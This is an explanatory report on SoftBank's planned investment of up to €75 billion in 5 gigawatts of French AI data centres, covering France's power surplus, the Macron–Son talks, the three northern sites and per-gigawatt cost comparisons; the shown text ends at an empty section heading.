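# SoftBank's plan to invest up to €75 billion in French data centres

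## Before 2026: SoftBank's AI spending and France's search for data centres

On 30 May 2026 the Japanese group SoftBank announced that it would develop and operate 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for artificial intelligence in France, at a cost of up to €75 billion. The first phase would cost €45 billion and provide 3.1 gigawatts at three sites in the northern region of Hauts-de-France by 2031 (SoftBank Group, 2026). France's most powerful data centre in the summer of 2025 had a capacity of 250 megawatts (0.25 gigawatts), according to *Énergies des territoires* (2025), a magazine that the state-owned electricity company EDF publishes for local authorities.

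### What a gigawatt of data centre means

A data centre is a secure building full of computers, with a large electricity supply, constant cooling and fast links to telecoms networks. An AI data centre contains specialised chips, mostly graphics processors, on which companies train AI models and then run them for users. EY (2025), an industry survey for the trade body France Datacenter, found that a single cabinet of AI machines uses more than 40 kilowatts and that a "large" deal in this market had grown from 50 megawatts to 300. Answering users' requests quickly can require machines near them, but training a model does not, so developers of AI sites can look well beyond the big cities.

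Operators size data centres by electrical power because customers rent power and because the machines inside will be replaced several times over a building's life. A one-gigawatt site is designed to draw up to a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. At full load for a year, it would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which is more than either of two totals published for French data centres in 2024. *Prospective d'évolution des consommations des centres de données en France* (de Montenay, Petit and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French environment agency ADEME, counted 352 active data centres and estimated that they used 8.16 TWh. *La consommation d'électricité des data centers en 2024* (2026), by the government's statisticians at SDES, gives a much lower figure of 4.3 TWh for 471 centres that each used more than a gigawatt-hour.

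A data centre uses some of its electricity for cooling, backup supply and offices. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total electricity consumption divided by the consumption of its computers. *Pour un numérique soutenable* (2026), from the telecoms regulator Arcep, gives the example of a site with a PUE of 1.5, which takes in 1.5 kilowatt-hours for every one that its computers use. Newer and larger centres have a lower PUE on average.

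An operator can reserve more power on the grid than its customers have contracted for. Fabrice Coquio, who heads the French arm of the American operator Digital Realty, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath on 12 May 2026 that the company had about 250 megawatts of computing power under contract with customers in France, while the grid connections of its seventeen buildings added up to 400 to 450 megawatts (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 43*, 2026). He said the company reserves enough to run at full load for at least thirty years, on machines that nobody has built yet. Actual use may fall far below the reservation. Sia Partners' *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique* (2026) cites a count by RTE, the operator of France's high-voltage grid, of eight data centres that held contracts for 800 megawatts and were drawing 120.

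SoftBank did not specify in its announcement whether the 5 gigawatts is the power for the computers alone or the total power drawn from the grid. Even at a PUE of 1.3, 5 gigawatts of computers would need 6.5 gigawatts from the grid, and the difference of 1.5 gigawatts is more than a typical nuclear reactor produces.

Coquio also told the inquiry that, as a rule of thumb, a data centre costs about €10 million a megawatt, including the building and its electrical and cooling equipment but not the customers' computers. SoftBank's €75 billion for 5 gigawatts comes to €15 million a megawatt.

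### SoftBank and Masayoshi Son

SoftBank Group is an investment holding company. It owns a majority of Arm, the British processor designer, and has stakes in telecommunications, robotics, internet services and clean energy companies. It also runs the Vision Funds, which invest in technology firms. Masayoshi Son founded the group and is still its chairman and chief executive.

Son's largest bet on AI is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. SoftBank has invested more than $30 billion in it for an 11 per cent stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *SoftBank to spend up to $87 billion on French AI data centers*. Before the French plan, the group had planned to build its AI data centres in the United States and Asia, and the French economy minister, Roland Lescure, called the French investment a first for SoftBank in Europe. SoftBank's American projects and its debts of more than $130 billion draw on the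 same funds as the French investment.

SoftBank plans a 10-gigawatt data centre in Ohio. To power it, the company has to build a gas-fired plant of about 9.2 gigawatts, at a cost of roughly $33 billion. In France, by contrast, it expects to connect to a grid that already has spare power. Son told the newspaper *La Tribune du Dimanche* that France's position as a producer and exporter of energy had been "absolutely decisive".

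### A surplus of electricity and a shortage of data centres

France generated 547.5 TWh of electricity in 2025, including 373 TWh from nuclear reactors, according to *BE 2025*, the annual review by the grid operator RTE. Low-carbon sources, including nuclear, supplied 95.2 per cent of the total. Consumption was flat at 451 TWh, about 6 per cent below its pre-pandemic level, so France exported 92.3 TWh more than it imported. This surplus was a record, equal to 17 per cent of the country's output and more than Belgium uses in a year. SoftBank's 5 gigawatts of data centres, running at full load all year, would use about 44 TWh, a little under half the surplus.

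France has had an electricity surplus like this once before. RTE's *BE 2025* traces the first one to the 1973 oil crisis, after which France built reactors quickly, bringing 48 into service between 1978 and 1989. Demand then grew more slowly than planners had projected, and France exported the excess. RTE regards the present surplus as another phase in the same sort of cycle, in which power stations take years or decades to build while demand can shift within months. This is a reason for some caution about whether the surplus will last for a buyer who wants power into the 2030s and beyond. France was a net importer in 2022, when many reactors were out of service. In 2025 it was a net exporter almost 99 per cent of the time, so the surplus was not limited to hours of high solar output.

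A large new electricity customer at home appeals to the French state because the switch from oil and gas to electricity has gone more slowly than planned. France earned €5.4 billion from power exports in 2025, while its fossil fuel imports cost €53 billion. According to RTE's review, speeding up the industrial and digital projects that would use the electricity in France is essential. France can offer developers cheaper power than Italy, with wholesale prices averaging €61 a megawatt-hour in 2025, against €116 in Italy. EY's survey lists other incentives for large data centres, including a lower electricity tax and a discount on grid charges, both with conditions.

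The government also thought that the country had too few data centres. A working group it had commissioned, the Groupe de travail numérique (2026), reported that more than half the electricity behind French digital activity is consumed abroad, in countries whose power is much dirtier. De Montenay and colleagues forecast that the foreign share will reach about two thirds by 2035 if present trends continue. The Sénat added that data on servers outside France may fall under foreign legislation. Storing data in France may not fully prevent this. Coquio, whose data centres are in France, confirmed to the inquiry that his parent company is subject to American law, and about half his customers come from outside Europe.

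How far behind France was depends on which data centres are counted. EY put France's installed capacity in 2024 at 714 megawatts, excluding centres that companies run for themselves, and forecast 0.9 gigawatts for 2025 and 1.0 to 1.1 for 2026. ADEME's wider inventory totals 2.6 gigawatts, according to Baldassin, Urvoy-Keller and Lopez Pacheco (2026). Coquio compared France with the Netherlands, which has a quarter of France's population and output. France overtook the Netherlands in installed capacity only at the end of 2025.

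In June 2025, EY forecast that France's commercial data centre capacity would be 2.5 to 2.7 gigawatts in 2031 and 4.0 to 4.3 gigawatts in 2035. The first phase of SoftBank's plan alone would exceed the 2031 figure, and the full plan would exceed the 2035 figure. Either EY badly underestimated the market, or much of the capacity that investors have since announced will be built late or not at all.

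### From the Paris summit to spring 2026

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron's government announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France over the following years. More practically, it offered a list of 35 sites suitable for data centres. Six belonged to EDF and eight were in Hauts-de-France.

Until then developers had mostly chosen their own sites, and they had clustered in the same places. The Paris region held 75 to 80 per cent of French commercial capacity in 2024. Clément Marquet, a sociologist at the engineering school Mines Paris, describes the consequences in *D'invisibles à stratégiques, quelles politiques d'aménagement pour les centres de données ?* In the suburbs north of Paris, data centres had used up the available electrical capacity by the mid-2010s, before local authorities had any means to govern them. In Marseille, about fifteen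 prospective projects would together need 1,000 megawatts, while the city itself needs 600. The state instead drew up its list from places with land and a strong grid connection within reach, and invited developers to build there. Marquet doubts that this amounts to planning. He says French policy seeks to attract investors without considering how to organise the territory, and that the size of the new projects raises democratic questions nobody has addressed.

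EDF had an advantage because old power stations leave large plots of industrial land beside high-voltage substations. At the summit, it promised digital companies ready-to-use plots with a grid connection, which it said would shorten projects by several years. It had picked four sites with about 2 gigawatts between them, according to Data Center Dynamics' *EDF calls for expressions of interest from data center developers*. On 3 March 2025, EDF opened its first two calls for expressions of interest, publicly inviting developers to propose projects for the sites (EDF, 2025). One call covered Montereau-Vallée-de-la-Seine, south-east of Paris, and the other covered La Maxe and Richemont in Lorraine. EDF also owns Bouchain, a former power plant that would become one of SoftBank's three sites.

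On 17 November 2025, eight and a half months after the call, EDF and the developer OpCore announced exclusive negotiations for a data centre of several hundred megawatts at Montereau. InfraVia's *EDF and OpCore to develop a high-power data center* (2025) puts OpCore's investment at about €4 billion. InfraVia manages the funds that own OpCore jointly with the telecoms group iliad. Even with a grid connection nearby and a willing owner, the site took most of a year to reach exclusive negotiations, which come before a binding contract.

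MLex's *France lists 26 ‘ready-to-use’ data center sites* (2025) reported that the government had added 26 sites to its list in June 2025, with notes on the power available at each, the type of land and whether local authorities were keen.

Companies also announced investments at Choose France, the annual summit, started by Macron in 2018, where the president presents pledges of foreign investment. The summit's totals measure intentions, since companies announce sums they expect to spend over several years, often before they have permits, customers or finance. Some pledges also restate earlier ones. ActuIA's *SoftBank in France* (2026), an article on a French AI news site, puts the pledges since the summit began at about €87 billion and notes that some have yet to produce a visible project.

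At the Choose France summit in May 2025, a consortium announced a 1.4-gigawatt AI campus on 70 hectares at Fouju, south-east of Paris, with a budget of between €8 billion and €50 billion. The wide range reflected how much was still undecided. The consortium's members are the Emirati fund MGX, the chipmaker Nvidia, the French AI company Mistral and the state investment bank Bpifrance. A voluntary public consultation on the project ran from 12 October to 23 November 2025.

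The Canadian investor Brookfield had pledged €20 billion at the February summit. Half was for a data centre on a former air base at Cambrai, in Hauts-de-France. Its eventual capacity was to be 1,000 megawatts, and EY expected 400 megawatts by 2030. Construction was due to start in 2026. As of 1 June 2026, ActuIA had found no public record of construction under the pledge, though work may have begun.

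Digital Realty, by contrast, had met its commitments of May 2025, often early, according to Coquio's testimony. He was under oath, though he has an interest in saying so. His company had been running data centres in France for twenty-six years and had customers for them. It had promised a further €5.2 billion by 2030, enough for 520 megawatts by his rule of thumb.

The fullest official account of progress before SoftBank's announcement is *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), a press release issued on 30 January by the Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique. The number of suitable sites had risen to 63, and developers had secured 26 of them. Of the thirteen investors who had announced projects at summits, more than three quarters had a site or were securing one. Developers of state-supported projects sought 28.6 gigawatts, of which 5.8 gigawatts, about a fifth, was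 for projects with both a site and a commitment on grid connection.

A grid commitment comes early in a data centre project. RTE had allocated 14 gigawatts of access rights to data centres by the end of November 2025, yet the data centres on its network consumed almost 1 TWh that year, an average draw of about 115 megawatts. In July 2026, RTE (2026) reported that around Paris alone it had connected six sites totalling 640 megawatts and was connecting about fifty more totalling 8 gigawatts. Marquet lists "phantom" data centres, projects that reserve power and never use it, among the grid operator's worries.

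The ministry's release also named five sites for a fast-track grid connection, RTE's quicker procedure for very large users at places chosen in advance. Each site could receive more than 700 megawatts within three to four years. Fouju and Montereau are in the Paris region, while Escaudain, the port of Dunkirk and Le Bosquel, a village south of Amiens, are in Hauts-de-France. By the end of January 2026, three of the five had a developer and the state was still awarding the other two. Dunkirk and Le Bosquel were both in SoftBank's plan four months later.

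## Spring 2026: how Macron and Son negotiated the plan

Macron proposed the idea to Son in Tokyo at the start of April 2026, and SoftBank announced the plan on 30 May. Between those dates, Son raised his offer from 2 gigawatts to 5, while French officials and SoftBank's staff found sites for the first 3.1 gigawatts. Most of what is public about those two months comes from Macron and Son, who both had reason to emphasise how fast and friendly the talks were, or from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

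### The meeting in Tokyo

Macron was in Japan from 31 March to 2 April, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Déclaration conjointe* (2026). In February, a French official said Macron hoped to strengthen economic ties with Japan in AI, nuclear power, aviation and space, according to Jiji Press' *France's Macron Planning Official Visit to Japan in April*. The war in the Middle East was dominating the visit by the time he landed, according to IntelliNews' *Macron visit to Japan overshadowed by Middle East crisis* (2026).

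Macron (2026), in *Déclaration du Président de la République en présence de Masayoshi Son*, the Élysée's text of his remarks on 1 June, said that he and Son had their first discussions in early April, during his visit to Japan. The Financial Times' *SoftBank pledges €75bn to build Europe’s biggest AI facility in France* also gives early April, citing people familiar with the meeting, and adds that the two men had dinner. Leodex's *SoftBank pledges €75 billion for Europe's largest AI facility in France* wrongly dates the meeting to 11 May, and European Business Magazine's *SoftBank Invests €75bn in France* also wrongly places it in May. The confusion probably arose because Bloomberg published the first report of the talks on 11 May and mentioned a "recent meeting" in Tokyo without dating it.

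The exact day is less clear. Macron spent the evening of 31 March with Japanese cultural figures, and the Embassy of Japan in France (2026) lists a working dinner as part of the summit between the two governments. One transcript of Macron's remarks at the Élysée has "April 1st", but the official text has only "early April".

On 1 June, standing beside Macron, Son gave the fullest account of their conversation. According to CEOInterviews' *President Macron and SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son Deliver Joint Statement in Paris* (2026), a transcript with several garbled place names, Macron asked whether SoftBank could build AI data centres in France using French electricity, and Son replied that it could, "if you have power". Macron then asked, "Masa, are you quick?", and Son said he was. Macron wanted something to announce at the Choose France summit on 1 June, then two months away, and asked how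 much Son could do. Son said he could try for 2 gigawatts but would need support, and Macron proposed that their teams work together on the locations and conditions.

Macron gave much the same account, saying he had challenged Son to be ready by 1 June. Because they were speaking at a joint appearance, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be, but the Financial Times had already reported a similar sequence of events. Its sources said Macron had pitched plentiful nuclear power and fast-tracked approval for AI facilities.

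Son proposed the size of the plan, and Macron set the deadline for political reasons. Macron had about a year left in office and could not stand again, and he wanted to be remembered as the president who put Europe back in the technology race, according to Bloomberg's *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026). His advisers called the AI effort "Project Marengo", after a battle that Napoleon won in 1800 through speed.

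### From 2 gigawatts to 5, and from $100 billion to €75 billion

Son was used to similar requests from the heads of companies. An approach from a head of state intrigued him, and he began to review the idea in earnest, according to a source for *SoftBank's Son in talks for major data centre project in France*, Lee, Antony and Berthelot's Bloomberg report of 11 May. By Son's account, which gives no date, he and Macron exchanged text messages after the Tokyo meeting and Son said he might try for 5 gigawatts.

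Two of Bloomberg's sources said that Son had floated investing as much as $100 billion in France, but that he might invest far less if he put other projects first, and that the details were still changing. Lee and colleagues noted that Son regularly revises a long list of investment ideas and had already announced hundreds of billions of dollars of AI infrastructure that did not yet exist. SoftBank declined to comment, and the Élysée did not respond.

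Nineteen days later the figure was "up to €75 billion". The Next Web's *SoftBank is investing €75 billion* describes this as smaller than the earlier figure of $100 billion, which was about €86 billion at the exchange rate Reuters used on 1 June. The ceiling had therefore fallen by roughly €11 billion, or 13 per cent.

The two figures may not cover the same things, though. Son said on 1 June that the €75 billion excluded chips and computer systems, which would cost several times as much. Bloomberg's sources did not say whether the $100 billion included them. SoftBank had spoken of $500 billion for 10 gigawatts at its Ohio project, or $50 billion a gigawatt. The Financial Times gives the same estimate for the cost including computers. At that price, $100 billion would pay for 2 gigawatts, the capacity Son had offered in Tokyo.

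If the $100 billion left out the computers, it would have paid for about 5.7 gigawatts at the €15 million a megawatt implied by the final plan. That is also plausible, since Son said on 1 June that SoftBank had secured sites for 3 gigawatts and was evaluating another 3. So after Son floated the $100 billion, the plan's capacity either more than doubled or shrank a little. Neither SoftBank in its announcement nor Macron in his speech explained the change, and the arithmetic alone is not enough to tell which happened.

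By the end of May, Macron was describing the €45 billion first phase as firm. He said officials had identified other sites for the rest of the programme, but he would not name them, because "on annonce quand c'est sûr" (we announce things when they are certain).

### What was settled by the end of May

Leodex wrote that the French facility would be able to make semiconductors based on designs from Arm, SoftBank's processor company. Nothing from the participants supports this. Neither Bloomberg's first report nor SoftBank's announcement on 30 May mentioned chip production. SoftBank did announce a factory complex at the port of Dunkirk. SoftBank will make enclosures for data-centre equipment in one part, and the French electrical equipment company Schneider Electric will assemble power modules in the other. Macron mentioned semiconductors on 1 June, but in a list of other projects at the summit.

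The claim about chips is more likely to be a misunderstanding, since Leodex also got the date of the Tokyo meeting wrong, though Son and Macron may have discussed chips privately and dropped the idea. Son did say that they had discussed making robots on the morning of 1 June, and that France might become a centre for making and exporting robots that use AI. Macron said they had identified new projects to produce robots in France, but again gave no details.

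After the talks, SoftBank had still not determined who would ultimately use the data centres or who would supply the computers, according to the Financial Times. Macron and Son had agreed on the amount of power, the locations and the announcement date. A developer can settle those before it has a customer, but it usually needs a customer before it can borrow most of the money.

### The officials and agencies behind the sites

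Macron thanked both teams for working closely together but did not name any of the negotiators. He also thanked his ministers, local authorities, the economy ministry's enterprise directorate (DGE) and Business France, the state agency that promotes foreign investment. He was thanking them for the whole effort to attract investors, so his remarks do not show what each body did for SoftBank.

In SoftBank Group's announcement, Maurice Georges, who runs the port of Dunkirk, and Patrice Vergriete, the city's mayor, said the project there resulted from close collaboration between the port authority, Business France and local stakeholders. They said the commitment of the state and RTE to "abundant, decarbonised electricity" had made it possible. At the same time, the port was running a competitive tender for another data centre at its Western Harbour.

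SoftBank had the president's invitation, but at Bouchain it also dealt with EDF, which owned the site and chose its developer. Bernard Fontana, EDF's chairman and chief executive, described SoftBank's proposal as the "project selected" for the site and spoke of the standards EDF applies when choosing projects. Tom's Hardware reported that EDF would hand the site over for conversion.

Roland Lescure, the economy minister, credited Macron's ambition and listed what the state had to offer: fast access to a reliable grid, skilled workers, and a government that works with local authorities to speed up procedures for strategic projects. Macron similarly said that the €45 billion had been put together in two months because energy was available and sites had been prepared with RTE and local authorities so that they could be connected as soon as possible.

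The state mainly offered electricity, land and speed. Neither SoftBank's announcement nor Macron's speech mentions a subsidy or a special electricity price, though SoftBank could still receive financial help, such as the existing discounts for large data centres. The public case for the deal rested on how soon SoftBank could connect to the grid, and a developer with customers waiting may value an early connection more than a grant.

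Much of this preparation came before the Tokyo dinner. By the end of January the government had already named Dunkirk and Le Bosquel for fast-track grid connections. At Montereau, EDF had needed most of a year just to reach exclusive negotiations. SoftBank and the French state announced three sites two months after their first conversation, which would have been very hard if they had had to find land first.

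### Son's own reasons

Son explained his decision in an interview with the newspaper *La Tribune Dimanche*, published on 30 May, the day SoftBank announced the plan. He said he had decided after meeting Macron in Tokyo in April, according to the news agency AFP's account of the interview in Free Malaysia Today, *SoftBank to spend €75bil on AI centres in France*. He gave two main reasons.

Son gave two reasons for investing in France. One was that he was very impressed that Macron was "so personally committed to ensuring France's economic success" (translation from Berthelot (2026), *SoftBank plans up to €75 billion investment in French AI centers*). The other was that France produces and exports energy, which he considered essential for data centres.

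Son said that catching up with the United States would be a challenge for most countries, and that Europe had to find a balance between innovation and regulation.

Son's compliment to Macron is weak evidence of what persuaded him, because an investor will naturally praise a president he is about to join at a summit. Son's remark about energy is easier to check, and it fits both France's record surplus and SoftBank's need to build its own power station in Ohio. His answer in Tokyo, as he told it, also made everything else conditional on electricity.

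SoftBank also had commercial reasons, which Son did not stress in the interview. Berthelot pointed out that more data centres might give it AI revenue that depended less on ChatGPT. When SoftBank later announced a joint venture for Le Bosquel with the data-centre company Sesterce, it emphasised that the site was close to Paris, Brussels, Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt, and could serve customers there with little delay. The Next Web suggested that war had made France a safer choice than the Gulf, where SoftBank belonged to a consortium planning 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi. The timing makes this plausible, but Son did not say it.

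### How much personal diplomacy mattered

A month after the summit, Stan (2026), in *Macron and Modi court tech CEOs in AI infrastructure race*, argued that personal diplomacy was deciding where AI data centres go. Stan wrote that the people who control the capital respond to heads of state, "not policy papers", and that Macron landed the SoftBank deal by texting Son. In Son's slightly different account, the invitation came in person and the messages came later, when Son was raising an offer he had already made.

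There is decent evidence that Macron's approach started the process. SoftBank had made no comparable investment in Europe, and Bloomberg's source said that Son began his serious review because a president had asked him. Macron also set a deadline for the talks. Bloomberg reported that he had also personally negotiated the Emirati fund MGX's pledge with the president of the United Arab Emirates, and that the planned capacity of that project had since doubled to 3 gigawatts.

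Son received attention from national leaders more often than the story implies. Macron was the fourth world leader to host him publicly in two years, according to The Currency's *Tech’s biggest bull was in despair*. When Macron made his offer, Son was already spending heavily on data centres and looking for places to build them. SoftBank had announced the Ohio project only in March, and the Financial Times reported that Son's wider plans for data centres had partly replaced Stargate, the $500 billion joint venture originally meant to build computing capacity for OpenAI alone.

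In September 2025, Keir Starmer's government in Britain hailed OpenAI's plan for a data centre in north-east England. OpenAI paused its British project in April 2026, the month when Macron and Son met, citing energy costs and regulation. The government's enthusiasm had not made up for expensive power. OpenAI has its own financial pressures, so the comparison with SoftBank is imperfect, but its stated reasons for pausing are nearly the opposite of those Son gave for choosing France.

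Macron's invitation probably led SoftBank to consider France that spring and to move quickly, and the available power and prepared sites probably allowed it to commit to 3.1 gigawatts by 30 May. Son might have come to France later without the invitation, but he probably could not have named three sites in two months without the earlier work by EDF, RTE and the local authorities.

The documents support the second half of that reading better than the first. Official records fix the dates of Macron's visit, and the government had published its list of fast-track sites in January, so nobody can have invented the preparation afterwards to make the deal look better. The accounts of the dinner conversation, the text messages and Son's change of mind come only from the participants or unnamed sources. Rose and Bridge, reporting for Reuters from the Élysée, gave the same version of the exchange about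 being quick as Son did, but he was their source.

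## 30 May 2026: what SoftBank committed to

SoftBank published two statements on 30 May, one on the whole French plan and one on the campus at Le Bosquel. In the first, SoftBank Group called the 5-gigawatt plan a "commitment" and put the investment at "up to €75 billion". Almost all the detail concerns the 3.1-gigawatt, €45 billion first phase at Dunkirk, Le Bosquel and Bouchain.

SoftBank said little about the rest of the programme except that it "also plans to develop additional sites across France", and gave no locations or date. The figures for this part, 1.9 gigawatts and up to €30 billion, are the total minus the first phase.

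### Two phases, often reported as one

Business France's *9th Summit Press Kit* (2026) assigns the first phase's €45 billion to the three northern sites and the remaining investment to "additional sites across the country". The summit's official total of €93 billion includes only SoftBank's first phase. Macron explained on 1 June that the rest "pourra arriver dans les années à venir" (may come in the years ahead). Earlier in the same remarks, he had described the €75 billion as money Son had already released. He gave that passage in English, and the Élysée published it in French.

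Some press accounts did not separate the phases. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, assigned the whole €75 billion to "three northern data centers". CoStar's *Choose France* (2026) likewise places the full package in Hauts-de-France. Counting the full €75 billion probably also explains the €110 billion in Chang's headline, which is more than the official summit total for all industries combined. The AI infrastructure pledges in Business France's press kit add up to about €110 billion if SoftBank's is counted as €75 billion, and about €80 billion if it is counted as €45 billion.

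The mistake may have started with Son. ActuIA quotes him telling *La Tribune Dimanche* "€75 billion in total, including €45 billion by 2031, in the Hauts-de-France", and a reader could easily think the region applies to the full €75 billion. Son also left out "up to" in that interview, and *SoftBank vows to spend $87.5 billion on AI centers in France* (Ricard and Malti, 2026) reported that SoftBank "will spend" €75 billion. Two days later, at the Élysée, Son said only that the €45 billion could rise to €75 billion, according to Rose and Bridge.

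ActuIA wrongly described the last €30 billion as conditional on the success of the first phase. SoftBank published no such condition and has not said what has to happen before the second phase starts.

### What the wording binds SoftBank to

A commitment made in a press release is not necessarily legally binding. SoftBank's statement named nobody who could force it to build 5 gigawatts or claim damages if it failed to.

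SoftBank said it would invest "up to" €75 billion, which sets a maximum but no minimum. It did not apply "up to" to the 5 gigawatts, so on a strict reading it could spend less than €75 billion and still meet its commitment, provided it built the full capacity. It called the €45 billion for the first phase "initial", which leaves room for that phase to cost more. It could spend anything from nothing to €30 billion on the rest of the programme without contradicting its figures for the money.

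At the foot of the page, SoftBank added a notice that its releases may contain forward-looking statements, that the information is "subject to change", and that actual results may differ materially. Listed companies use such notices to protect themselves against investors who relied on a forecast that turned out wrong. A longer version appears in SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026), its investor briefing of 6 August. There SoftBank says that it does not guarantee future performance or have to update its forecasts, and gives its ability to raise funds as one of the risks. It also lists "plans" among the words that typically mark a forward-looking statement. SoftBank used that word in May for both phases, saying that the first "includes plans to deliver" 3.1 gigawatts. The notice means that SoftBank offered investors a forecast. Because the notice is routine, it is not a sign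 of special doubts about France.

### Contracts at the three sites

SoftBank disclosed no binding contract for any of the three data centres on 30 May. This is clearest at Bouchain, where EDF had chosen SoftBank as preferred bidder for a 400-megawatt centre, but SoftBank still had to carry out technical, environmental and administrative studies. During those studies, the two companies were to sign a preliminary construction lease, an agreement for a tenant to build on the owner's land. They would sign the final lease only after SoftBank had its permits.

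SoftBank announced that a joint venture it controls had "been selected" to develop and operate a 1-gigawatt campus at Le Bosquel, after the local federation of communes called for expressions of interest. SoftBank did not mention a lease, a land purchase or a construction contract. SoftBank and its partner Sesterce must have reached some agreement to form the venture, but they did not publish the terms.

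The only signed agreement that Macron mentioned on 1 June was SoftBank's partnership with Schneider Electric, which concerns the factories at Dunkirk. SoftBank's lawyers at White & Case wrote that they had advised on the "transaction", but they described it in the same words as SoftBank's announcement and didn't name a contract. The firm assigned more than a dozen lawyers, which is more than an announcement alone would usually need, so SoftBank may have signed agreements that it kept private.

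In its August briefing, SoftBank listed the main changes in its assets between March and June. It had acquired ¥726 billion (about $4.5 billion) of power and data-centre assets in the United States and made ¥613 billion of advance payments for more. It listed nothing comparable for France. Large French payments would have been surprising, since the quarter ended only a month after the announcement, but the American entries show how a project appears in the accounts once SoftBank has started paying for it.

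Macron called the first phase firm, which may be fair as a statement of political intent. SoftBank had named the sites, and at two of them it had beaten other candidates or at least gone through a selection process. But it did not yet have a lease at Bouchain, the site with the most detailed published terms.

### The cost per gigawatt

The plan averages €15 billion per gigawatt. The first phase costs about €14.5 billion per gigawatt, and the rest at most €15.8 billion. The later capacity therefore looks about 9 per cent more expensive, but the difference is probably not meaningful, because €75 billion is a round ceiling and SoftBank has not chosen the later sites.

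Son put the cost of SoftBank's Ohio project at $500 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank's Son Says Ohio Data Center to Be $500 Billion Project* (2026). That is about €43 billion a gigawatt at the exchange rate Reuters used on 1 June. The French plan costs roughly a third as much per gigawatt of headline capacity.

The gas-fired plant in Ohio accounts for little of the gap. Japan is funding it with $33.3 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy*. If Son's $500 billion includes that sum, removing it lowers the Ohio price only from $50 billion to about $47 billion a gigawatt. The remaining difference is too large for land or labour to explain, but computers could account for it.

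Published estimates can be used to test this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of an American AI data centre at $44 billion for each gigawatt its servers draw. Of this, $30 billion pays for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land, buildings, labour, and electrical and cooling equipment. The brokerage Bernstein estimates a lower total of $35 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia has given $50 billion to $60 billion. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a more recent estimate of $47 billion for centres with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

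JLL, a property consultancy, puts the cost of data centre buildings alone at $11.3 million a megawatt, or $11.3 billion a gigawatt, in its 2026 outlook, according to *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* gives the same figure, probably from the same source, and compares it with $7.7 million in 2020. JLL's figure excludes fitting out the building for AI, which *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost* puts at up to $25 million more per megawatt.

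Other companies' French projects are a closer comparison. Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France* covers a 700-megawatt campus at Escaudain, in the same region as SoftBank's three sites. The other French figures in the table come from Business France's press kit.

| Project or estimate | What the money covers | € billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Data4, Escaudain | Four data centres | 7.1 |
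| Phoenix Group, France | Data centres | up to 8 |
| Verne and Ardian, Paris region | Data-centre campus | up to 10 |
| Epoch AI estimate, United States | Everything except computers | 12 |
| **SoftBank, first phase** | **Not stated on 30 May** | **14.5** |
| **SoftBank, remaining programme** | **Not stated on 30 May** | **up to 15.8** |
| Bernstein estimate | Buildings and computers | 30 |
| Nebius, Béthune | Cloud infrastructure and services | more than 33 |
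| Epoch AI estimate, United States | Buildings and computers | 38 |
| SoftBank, Ohio | Not broken down | 43 |

SoftBank's planned spending per gigawatt in France is higher than every figure for buildings alone and about half the lowest figure that includes computers. Nebius plans to spend more than twice as much per gigawatt on a project that the press kit describes as integrated, from the building to cloud services.

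The result is the same however SoftBank counts its gigawatts. If a gigawatt refers to the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI's estimate falls to about $30 billion a gigawatt, but 5 gigawatts, including the computers, would still cost about €129 billion.

SoftBank did not say in its statement whether the €75 billion included the computers. Son said two days later that it did not, and the arithmetic supports his remark.

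It is less clear why SoftBank's buildings would cost up to twice as much per gigawatt as Data4's. Machines packed more densely need more expensive cooling and power equipment, and SoftBank may have set its maximum above what it expects to spend. It may also be counting only the computers' power, while others count the full capacity of the grid connection. Adjusting for that difference, at the ratio of 1.3 that Epoch AI considers typical, would raise Data4's figure to about €9 billion per gigawatt, still well below SoftBank's.

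### The cost with computers inside

At Epoch AI's price for hardware, equipping 5 gigawatts of computing once would cost about $150 billion, or €129 billion. Adding SoftBank's €75 billion brings the total to just over €200 billion. Bernstein's lower estimate attributes somewhat under 60 per cent of the total cost to computing hardware, which would make the total about €160 billion. Son's "several times" the cost of the buildings looks high for a single set of machines, which would cost 1.7 times as much as the buildings at Epoch AI's price, but it is plausible if he was including replacements.

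The annual cost of the sites depends heavily on how often the computing equipment is replaced. In a later model of a typical American site with 1 gigawatt of computers, Epoch AI estimates a total cost of $8.5 billion a year, including the purchase of buildings and machines spread over their useful lives. The total is about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven. At the same cost per gigawatt, 5 gigawatts in France would cost around €36 billion a year, with a range of €30 billion to €56 billion. Within about two years, the cost of equipping and running the sites would therefore match or exceed the whole sum that SoftBank announced.

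These are American prices, and the model assumes that one of the largest cloud companies owns and runs the site. French electricity prices would change the total only a little, because Epoch AI's assumptions imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year for each gigawatt, or 7 per cent of the annual cost. Even free electricity would save less than keeping the machines in use for one more year could.

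### What SoftBank left out

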